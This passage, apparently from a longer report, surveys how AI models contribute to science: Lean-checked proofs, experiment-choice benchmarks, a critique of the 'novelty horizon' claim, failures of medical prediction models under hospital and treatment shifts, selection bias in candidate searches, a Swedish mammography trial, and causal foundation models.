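A theorem describes mathematical objects, which may not resemble anything in nature. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can give a fluid infinite speed at some points, which is impossible in nature, according to Scientific American. The proof therefore reveals a defect in the equations, but researchers would need measurements to find where real water or air departs from them.

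A correct proof may also explain very little. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only the code for the Riemann proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The checks show that the code proves the statement, Torres adds, but they don't explain the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI similarly calls its own October manuscripts "a form of raw research data". Two of the three computer scientists who first proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis are now helping to lead a team that will examine and explain its refutation. Experts have already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

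How much the model contributed also varies. Most of OpenAI's early October results came from a single prompt, while the Riemann proof took months of guidance from an expert. Alpöge started in an easier setting, then steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports his account that a key suggestion near the end came from Claude.

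### When the check is an experiment

In biology and chemistry, models can also produce candidates quickly, but checking them takes longer. OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had thousands of agents analyse existing data on what happens in mouse brain cells when genes are disrupted. The agents, using a model called GPT-Rosalind, went through data from millions of cells in 32 minutes and connected the effects with the scientific literature. They proposed a set of possible mechanisms for scientists to test, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). Only new experiments can show how many of these mechanisms are real.

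Success rates in experimental tests vary widely. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the 489 Mac1 ligands correctly, but only about 29 of the 1,000 genes (3%) that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked in the cell-image search were hits. A 3% success rate can still be worthwhile if each test is cheap and a hit is valuable, but it would be useless to a doctor who can try only one treatment. Geneformer proposed targets for heart muscle disease that later experiments supported, which shows that a model can make a useful proposal without having learned how genes regulate one another.

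Repeating an experiment can partly make up for its unreliability. In the example with 3,000 ideas, a second test of the 153 that passed would leave about ten, and a third would leave few besides the three correct ones. This works only if the false positives are due to chance. If a confounder causes them, as one may in the biologist's records of genes X and Y, a wrong idea can pass every time.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

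AI research gives models unusually good conditions for experimenting, because the experiments run on computers, the researcher controls nearly everything, and a score comes back within hours. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose such experiments. In each of eight research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 AI chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by a human from a pool of 24 experts.

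Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, so it would need a little over four hours of computing to match a score that took the best expert ten. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because, when extra computing raises a score only slightly, a model that does slightly better can match an expert's score with far less computing.

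The same model, Opus 5.5, repaired and correctly explained only 17% of the hidden faults in ACED, the benchmark that includes the simulated greenhouse. In TasteVal, a change that raises the score counts even if the model doesn't know why it works. Familiarity with AI research should also help in TasteVal, whereas background knowledge did not help in ACED.

TasteVal gives every model its research problem. Choosing a problem is harder to grade because there is no quick way to find out whether a question was worth asking. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

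*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts may have preferred the weaker proposal in some pairs, so agreeing with them isn't the same as being right. But if a model can't predict expert opinion here, we would need other evidence that its own choices are better.

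Liu and colleagues expected foundation models to develop from tools into collaborators and finally into independent scientists that pose their own questions. The results on choosing problems suggest that models have made the least progress on the last step.

Ordinary research includes some tasks that are easy to check and many that aren't. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, built a test from its own employees' regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the grading scheme. A month later, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real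 work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

One possible reason is that much of this work has no equivalent of Lean. Lean can reliably check each of a model's 3,000 attempts at a proof, but a model that writes a research plan has to judge the plan itself. If it rates a mediocre plan highly, it has little reason to write another.

### Is there a novelty horizon?

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) argue that language models can't produce valid scientific data beyond their training distribution, and that this rules out genuinely new discoveries. They place a task beyond the "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training examples), causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or information from after the end of training.

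As a boundary for what a model can do, the convex hull is a poor choice. To lie inside it, a new example must at least fall between the smallest and largest training values of every variable. With n training examples and d independent variables, the chance of that is

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d.$$

For 1,000 examples and 5,000 variables, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Real variables are correlated, which raises the chance, but in data with many variables an ordinary new case can easily lie outside the hull. Models often handle such cases well. For text, a weighted average of two examples has no clear meaning until someone chooses a way to turn sentences into numbers.

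The evidence comes from a single experiment. Kimuya and colleagues measured a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, and had a language model write scripts to generate data for the same circuit. One script was based only on the basic voltages and currents, and the other on a full description of the procedure, including the parts and the averaging of 10,000 samples. The researchers also asked for numbers directly, without a script. The same model wrote both scripts, although the paper discusses GPT-5.2, Claude and Llama as examples of language models.

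The generated data were clearly wrong. Voltage, current and resistance matched almost perfectly, with a typical discrepancy of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real measurements, where voltage and current each have their own noise. A discrepancy as small as 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms is computer rounding error, so the script had probably calculated one of the three columns from the others. The script with the full description also kept all its voltages below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect, so its data missed the behaviour the experiment was about.

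Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the limit is built into language models, because even the full description didn't help. But one model's failure on one circuit isn't enough evidence for a conclusion about every language model and every prompt. A line or two of code adding independent noise to each column would remove the most striking error.

The proofs of 2026 either contradict the broader claim about discovery or make it trivial. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so the proof can't have been in Claude's training data. If that places the task beyond the horizon, a language model has helped to cross it. A defender could instead place the task within the horizon because the proof combines known ideas, and Torres cites a number theorist's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In that case, the horizon doesn't prevent major discoveries.

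A narrower version of the claim still holds for both models and people, because no amount of reasoning can replace a missing measurement. A description of a circuit doesn't determine the exact readings of one particular sensor on a particular day, and the biologist's records don't determine what happens when she switches on gene X. But a model that is allowed to take measurements can get the missing data. GPT-5 worked out most of NewtonBench's altered laws of physics this way, even though no textbook contains them.

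The paper's checks may be more useful for catching invented data than for finding the limits of language models. A journal could test whether the voltage and current in a submitted dataset have independent noise, though this would miss invented data with such noise added.

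## What goes wrong when such predictions guide decisions?

Lean rejects a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, so the error wastes only computing time. But a wrong prediction about a patient may be discovered only after a doctor has acted on it. Sometimes the error is never discovered, because the doctor's action changes the outcome that would have exposed it.

### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project set out to predict which people with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (Here the AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as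 riskier than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

The project decided not to use the networks on patients because a less accurate system, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern really was in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and a hospital that followed them would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

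The low predicted risk was correct for asthma patients who received the usual care. But to decide whether to admit an asthma patient, the hospital needed to know the patient's risk of death without admission. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care.

The researchers could have fixed this one error in the networks, but they could not tell what other errors the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and therefore looked safe. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it just by changing the weight for asthma. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still read, with a separate graph for each characteristic. It also rated asthma as protective, along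 with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Deleting such a term removes a dangerous rule but doesn't show what the actual risk is. Estimating that would require data on similar patients who stayed at home, or medical knowledge from elsewhere.

### A model that becomes more accurate by doing harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual checks can miss such an error after a hospital starts using a model. In the paper's example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves the treatment for patients it predicts will live longer.

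Some invented numbers show the trap. Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and these are the shares who survive six months:

| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |

The centre used to give everyone radiotherapy, so the model correctly predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing tumours. Under the new policy, only patients with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy, which does nothing for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose a treatment that would have helped, and overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

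The AUC would also have risen if the centre had previously treated nobody and the new treatments had helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a treatment harms no one and doctors start giving it only to patients with a good outlook, the AUC can't fall. The AUC therefore can't show whether the change was for the better. Their proof covers the simple case where a single yes-or-no characteristic guides the decision and the previous policy was to treat everyone or no one.

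Another common check is *calibration*, or whether, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model would fail this check here, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But a good model can fail it too. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted. In the setting of the proof, a model that stays calibrated after doctors start using it has not changed any patient's chances.

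The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. At this medical centre, retraining would hide the harm, because the new model would predict 20% for fast-growing tumours, pass the calibration check and appear to confirm that treating those patients is futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, which means estimating both columns of the table.

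### The hospital in the slide

A pathologist diagnoses cancer by looking at a thin slice of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan these slices in slightly different ways. Pathology foundation models learn from millions of images of such slices and turn each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. Developers then train a smaller classifier on these numbers, for example to distinguish benign tissue from malignant.

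De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested what makes a model give two patches similar numbers. For each patch, they took the 50 patches with the most similar numbers and divided how many showed the same type of cancer by how many came from the same hospital. The ratio exceeded 1 for only one of ten models, Virchow2, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2 it was 0.74, and a simple classifier using that model's numbers identified the hospital with 99% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%.

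Being able to identify the hospital from a model's numbers doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on it. But de Jong and colleagues also examined cases where a classifier that copies the label of similar patches chose the wrong cancer. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading patch came from the same hospital as the test patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes a clearer case from a 2026 study of 20 models. A classifier confidently labelled an obviously malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

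The risk is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, as when a cancer centre supplies the malignant slides and a general hospital the benign ones. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) varied this correlation while keeping the number of training slides fixed and testing on slides without it. As the correlation grew stronger, most classifiers became much less accurate. At the extreme, every malignant slide comes from one hospital and every benign slide from the other, so a classifier cannot learn from the labels which differences indicate malignancy and which only indicate the hospital.

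Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, tested whether a patient's predicted prognosis stayed the same when different laboratories and scanners handled the tissue. They had two slices of the same tumour from each of 2,875 people with bowel cancer, one prepared and scanned in the UK and the other stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. Classifiers predicted whether each patient would do well or badly. Two versions of the same patient's tissue got the same prediction only about 75% of the time with the least consistent of eight foundation models, and between 85% and 91% of the time with the six most consistent. In the remaining cases, the prognosis depended on which laboratory or scanner had handled the sample or, occasionally, on a real difference between the two slices.

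A model can also become useless at a new hospital without missing more cancers. In *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) set a threshold at which their classifiers flagged at least 94% of the breast slides that needed attention. On the original collection, the classifiers also cleared about half of the benign slides, which would save pathologists some work. At a hospital in Granada that used a different make of scanner, they still flagged the worrying slides but cleared only 0% to 7% of the benign ones, so a pathologist there would have had to read almost every slide.

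Besides raising false alarms, the classifiers tended to rate usual ductal hyperplasia, which doctors just monitor, as more worrying than atypical ductal hyperplasia, which often leads to surgery. This finding rests on only 19 slides. Another program could perfectly identify which of the two sources a patch came from, even when the patch showed fat, which contains no diagnostic information. The shift therefore seems to come from how the hospitals made the images.

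### Corrections for hospital signatures

The simplest corrections adjust the numbers after the foundation model has produced them. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) subtracted each hospital's average from its slides. The method needs only ten unlabelled slides from a new hospital, but across five Korean hospitals it raised the AUC of their main classifier only from 0.820 to 0.827, a gain that could be due to chance. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a more elaborate statistical correction, and it made results worse in 34 of 48 set-ups. In Granada, two corrections of this kind added only two to five percentage points to the share of benign slides cleared for three of the four foundation models. Resetting the threshold with 100 local slides didn't restore the original performance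 either.

Henriksen and colleagues got better results by scanning the same slices on several machines and penalising the classifier during training whenever its predictions differed between scans. Agreement between scans of a patient's tissue then exceeded 93% for six of the eight foundation models. Accuracy often improved too. On a second task, predicting whether an early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

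*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) applies the same idea to the foundation models, using matching tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners. All seven models tested became less sensitive to which hospital a slide came from and better at a set of 38 cancer classification tasks, although several models' probabilities became less well calibrated.

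The matched scans probably help because they are a small experiment. The tissue stays the same and only the scanner changes, so any change in the numbers must come from the scanner. The difference between two hospitals' averages may come partly from the staining and partly from the patients, so a correction that subtracts it can remove useful information.

Some tests find no serious problem. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, reports that three foundation models performed encouragingly well despite changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

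### Searching for the best candidate

Scientists often use a model to pick the most promising of many candidates, such as possible drugs. This creates a problem even if the model is unbiased and no hospital, scanner or doctor interferes.

Suppose there are 10,000 candidates whose true values are spread around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model's prediction for each is the true value plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the highest prediction has a predicted value of about 5.4, but its true value averages only about 2.7. It came first partly because it is good and partly because the model overrated it. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the expected true value of a candidate with prediction p is

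$$p \times \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. With equal standard deviations, half of the apparent advantage is error. When the errors are three times as large as the true differences, nine tenths of it is:

| Standard deviation of the error | Prediction for the top candidate | Its true value, on average | Best true value after testing the top 100 |
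|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

A wider search increases the gap between the top candidate's predicted and true values. With an error of 3, the top candidate out of a million would have a prediction of about 15 and a true value of about 1.5. This candidate is slightly better than the one a narrower search would find, but its prediction is much higher.

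A benchmark wouldn't give much warning, because it normally reports the error on typical candidates. In the second row of the table, the model overestimates its top-ranked candidate by 2.7 on average, although its average error over all 10,000 candidates is zero. The search itself creates a distribution shift by selecting candidates that the model overestimates.

The effect is much stronger if the model is worse at judging unfamiliar candidates. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 are unlike anything in the training data, and that the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 for those candidates and still 1 for the rest. The top candidate will then almost always come from the unfamiliar 1%. Its predicted value will be about 25 and its true value, on average, about 0.25, so choosing it is hardly better than picking at random. A program that invents new candidates to maximise the prediction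 can easily end up proposing unfamiliar ones like these.

### When errors are cheap and when they aren't

The last column of the table shows why drug researchers can work with poor predictions. If a laboratory can accurately test the model's top 100 candidates, the best one it finds will be worth about 3.2, even when the model's errors are three times as large as the differences it is meant to predict. The best of 100 random candidates would be worth about 2.5. The model's overestimates do little damage because researchers can rely on the measurements instead.

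Some bad decisions can be reversed. For example, a greenhouse manager who follows bad irrigation advice loses some of the crop but can turn the water down again.

A patient, by contrast, can't try 100 treatments and keep the best one. Feedback can also take years, as when a program overlooks a tumour.

Rare disasters provide very few chances to test a model, and a model with excellent average scores can still fail to predict them. For example, a weather model trained on data without strong tropical cyclones wrongly predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. A coastal town that gets such a storm once in 50 years can't wait for more data before deciding whether to trust the forecast.

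In automated laboratories, a program chooses experiments, runs them and learns from the results. Frequent measurements correct the model quickly, but the program optimises whatever the instruments record. Suppose a laboratory judges 10,000 candidates by how brightly a dye glows, and ten of them happen to glow without the dye. A perfectly efficient search would rank those ten first, and repeating the measurement would give the same result. A different kind of test would expose the mistake, if someone has planned one before the program spends its budget on variations of the ten. Models of gene perturbations pose a related risk. They predict too little difference between cell types, so they could lead such a laboratory to pursue a target that matters only in cell types other than the one being studied.

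### What a randomised trial adds

These problems do not show that acting on predictions is usually harmful. The best evidence of benefit in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial with about 106,000 women. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other half, a program called Transpara marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that a single radiologist could read most of them. Transpara is a specialised program, not a foundation model, but the trial shows what evidence of benefit from a foundation model would look like.

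Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from calling back more healthy women. Earlier results from the trial had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial found that the program was no worse than a second radiologist by this measure, within a margin set in advance.

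A benchmark of old mammograms could have shown how well the program recognises cancers that doctors have already identified. A trial tests the whole procedure, so unlike the benchmark, it can show how radiologists behave when they see the program's markings, whether they rely on the program too much, and how many women later turn out to have a cancer that everyone missed.

Random assignment also removes confounding. If hospitals had chosen whether to adopt the program, those that did might also have had better radiologists or younger patients, which would have distorted any comparison with other hospitals.

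For models that guide treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised* trial, which assigns the model to some caregivers and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients would survive six months where doctors used the model, compared with 50% where they didn't. The trial would reveal the harm that the rising AUC had concealed, even if nobody understood the model.

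The Swedish trial tested one version of one program in one country's screening system, and the experience in Granada is a reason not to assume that the result applies where the equipment is different. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls for studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused illness, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many.

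## What reduces the failures or gives warning of them?

A randomised trial is the best way to test the effects of acting on a model's predictions, but it takes years and covers only one procedure in one setting. Before a trial, developers can try to make failures rarer by changing the model's training data or the equations built into it, and users can look for warning signs of failure.

### Practice on simulated interventions

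A model that learns from passive recordings never sees an intervention. A *causal foundation model* sees millions of them, all simulated. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, describe the training as a loop:

1. Draw a random structural causal model.
2. Use it to generate a table of observations.
3. Set the treatment to 0 or 1 in the same causal model and record the outcomes.
4. Show a network the table, and adjust its parameters so that it gives those outcomes a higher probability.

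After training, the network's parameters stay fixed. A researcher gives the network a table of real observations, and it predicts the outcomes under do(T = 1) and do(T = 0). The estimated effect is the difference between the average predicted outcomes under these two interventions.

Ordinary tabular foundation models also learn from random causal models, but they only predict missing entries. To test what the simulated interventions add, Robertson and colleagues trained a matching model, Dont-PFN, on the same systems to predict ordinary observations. Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions significantly better. In simulated tests with six causal diagrams, it did about as well as methods that were given the true diagram. Training Do-PFN took only 48 hours on a single graphics card.

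None of this gets around the causal hierarchy theorem, as the two gene systems show. The network's best possible prediction is an average over all simulated systems ψ, weighted by how probable each one is given the data D:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1), D) = \sum_\psi P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1), \psi)\,P(\psi \mid D).$$

Suppose 70% of the simulated systems that produce such records work like system A, where X controls Y, and 30% work like system B, where a hidden regulator controls both. The two kinds fit the records equally well, so adding more cells doesn't change the 70% and 30% weights. The prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, but the true value is 0.9 if the real system works like A and 0.5 if it works like B. The 0.78 depends on the developer's choice of simulations, and a reader can't distinguish it from a well-established probability of 0.78 by looking at the number.

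A second model, CausalPFN, predicts a distribution over the *average* outcome, which could show two peaks, at 0.5 and 0.9. But Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, trained it only on simulated systems that satisfy *ignorability*, meaning that the recorded variables account for all confounding. It should therefore predict 0.9 with growing confidence, which would be wrong if the cells work like system B. The tutorial *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains a proof that CausalPFN's estimate approaches the truth as the data grow if and only if the simulated systems make the effect identifiable. It also describes newer models that return a range of possible effects, which would suit questions like the one about irrigation and erosion.

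### How good are the estimates?

Stith and colleagues compared three causal foundation models with conventional methods on data about a job-training programme and its effect on earnings. The participants' characteristics are real, but their earnings are simulated, so the true effect is known. The simulation used only recorded characteristics, so there is no hidden confounder. The comparison groups came from two American surveys, CPS and PSID.

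| Method | Error in the average effect, CPS | Error in the average effect, PSID | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Weighting people by their chance of treatment | 15% | 8% | – |

CausalPFN was competitive with the carefully tuned conventional method in the fourth row and about a hundred times faster. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank the estimated effect almost to zero. The test favours CausalPFN because it satisfies the exact assumption built into CausalPFN's simulations. Cresswell also helped develop CausalPFN.

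Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, simulated 40 systems and tested foundation models on several versions of each. The data and the true effects stayed the same, but the recorded variables differed: the confounder itself, an instrument, a variable on the path from treatment to outcome, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. In three of these four versions, the lowest error came from TabPFN, an ordinary tabular foundation model, combined with the right formula for the situation, such as the front-door formula. CausalFM, a causal foundation model, was best when there was an instrument. When the researchers recorded nothing about the confounder, most models' errors rose sharply.

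They also changed the systems in two ways. First, they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, which does not change the treatment's effect, but CausalPFN's estimates changed. Second, they doubled the true effect, which should double the estimate, but Do-PFN's estimates followed this change poorly. The comparison is a little unfair to CausalPFN and Do-PFN, because they received an instrument or a noisy measurement as an ordinary column, while the TabPFN methods were given the correct formula. But an analyst who knows which formula applies can use it in practice too.

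So causal foundation models mainly save an analyst the labour of choosing and tuning a method for every dataset, provided that the real system resembles the simulated ones. This condition is hard to check, and a mismatch can make the estimate wrong even when the effect is identifiable. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a bias that arises from such a mismatch. Stith and colleagues report that the likely reason is too little confounding in the simulations.

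### Teaching language models with causal simulators

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses simulation to train language models. One language model writes a small causal system as a Python program, adding one variable at a time, and automatic checks reject programs that crash or contain causal loops. The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so recalled facts don't help. A second model answers questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and running the program shows which answers are right. Fine-tuning uses only the correct solutions, starting with systems of two variables and working up to eight.

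The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and tested it on new programs with up to ten variables. An answer counted only if every requested variable was right:

| Model | Programs with meaningless names | Medical programs, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
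| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

About half of the gain carried over to medical programs, where a slightly larger and newer model did better without special training. Tests from other sources also showed gains, though most were smaller. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 39.6% on causal versions of school mathematics problems, and from 1–6.5% to 5.5–15.5% on three small networks from the statistics literature.

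These questions are quite different from the ones language models got wrong in CausalDS. CauSim gives the model every rule of the system, such as that a patient with no vaccinations counts as "naive" and one with some counts as "primed". The model must work out what follows from the rules, but never has to infer them from data. When several counterfactual outcomes are possible, CauSim accepts any one of them. The training therefore addresses mistakes in working out what a known mechanism implies, and gives no practice in abstaining when the evidence doesn't determine the answer. Astorga and colleagues caution that better answers don't guarantee that a model has learned the mechanisms.

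### Features that stay predictive everywhere

Another approach uses real data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or laboratories, and looks for features that have the same relation to the outcome in all of them. Suppose one pendulum workshop fits bobs of 2 kilograms per metre of rod, and another fits bobs of 1 kilogram per metre. A pendulum with a 2-kilogram bob has a period of about 2.0 seconds in the first workshop and 2.8 seconds in the second, but the relation between length and period is the same in both. A method that penalises relations that differ between environments would therefore drop weight and keep length.

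The best-known version is *invariant risk minimisation*, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019. In its practical form, training minimises

$$\sum_e \left( R_e(f) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2 \right),$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the error of predictor f in environment e. The second term is zero if scaling the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the error in that environment, and λ sets how much this matters. In their demonstration, the colour of handwritten digits predicted the label in training, but the relation reversed in the test. Ordinary training got about 17% of the test cases right and the new method about 67%, where the best possible score from shape alone was 75%.

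Results on less artificial data were disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many such methods on seven image datasets, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. One difficulty is choosing λ without seeing the new environment. Another is that the available environments may not expose the shortcut. For example, if both workshops fitted 2 kilograms per metre, weight would pass the test as well as length does.

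The matched scans in pathology worked better, probably because the researchers designed the environments and changed only the scanner. Where a project can afford to collect such pairs, doing so seems more useful than designing a better penalty for data from whichever hospitals happened to supply it.

### Equations inside the model

Developers can also build the known part of a mechanism into the model. In NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024), a conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air from physical equations at each time step. A neural network then adds the effects of processes too small for the solver's grid, such as clouds. The developers trained both parts together on past weather from ERA5.

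NeuralGCM's neural network processes one vertical column of air at a time. This should help with unfamiliar weather, because a new large-scale pattern can consist of fairly ordinary columns. In one test, NeuralGCM's developers used versions of it and GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 to forecast the following five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

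A warmer climate is a harder test for NeuralGCM. When the researchers made the sea surface 1 or 2 degrees warmer, the model responded much as climate scientists expect, for example with more warming over land than over the ocean. At 4 degrees, its response departed from those expectations. The equations of motion still hold in a warmer world, but the network learned its corrections from the present climate, so they may not apply there. Some long runs also became unstable. In one set of 37 simulations, 22 stayed stable for the full 40 years.

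Built-in equations therefore reduce how much the model has to extrapolate, but some extrapolation remains. They also require a solver through which developers can train the network, and equations worth building in, which biologists lack for a whole cell. Smaller changes to a model's design can also help, as the short context did for planetary orbits, but there the researchers already knew the law they were looking for. Making models larger was not a reliable substitute in PhysBiasBench.

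### Tests that can expose a failure

A laboratory that wants to use a model to predict the effects of silencing genes in a new type of cell should first compare the model's predictions with a simple baseline, such as the average response or the response measured in another cell line. This comparison takes very little effort, and it would have shown that many early results on cell models were less impressive than they seemed.

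An evaluation should also sort its test cases by their distance from the training data. If a model gets 90% of 800 familiar cases right and 30% of 200 unfamiliar ones, its overall score is 78%, but a laboratory that works only on unfamiliar cases should expect 30%. Sorting requires access to the training data, which companies often keep private. It also requires a sensible measure of distance. For ligands, comparing chemical formulas was not enough.

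*Leakage* means that information about the test answers has reached the model during its development. This can happen through near-duplicates, or when two tissue samples from the same patient are split between the training and test sets. Researchers can search for both problems, but only in data they have. The surest protection is to record the model's predictions before doing the experiment.

A claim about the effect of an intervention has to be tested with a real intervention. For example, to test a model's predictions about which genes are important, a laboratory would silence some genes and leave control cells untouched. It should choose at least some of the genes at random, because testing only the model's top-ranked genes shows how many of those are important, but not how many important genes the model missed.

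Another easy check is to test whether a method finds effects that can't exist. Jung and colleagues used three randomised trials and had each method estimate the treatment's effect on something measured *before* the treatment, such as patients' count of a type of immune cell in a trial of HIV drugs. The true effect is zero for every participant, so any estimate far from zero is an error. In a trial of bonuses for unemployed people in Illinois, Do-PFN had the largest error of ten methods and CausalFM the smallest. But CausalFM had also shrunk the real effect of job training almost to zero, and a method that always estimates zero would pass this check perfectly. The check therefore needs to be paired with a test where the effect is known and isn't zero.

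### When models disagree

Researchers also train an *ensemble* of models, with different random starting parameters or on different parts of the data, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This is a different use of the word from the weather forecasts described earlier, where an ensemble was a set of possible futures. Training ten models takes about ten times as much computation as training one.

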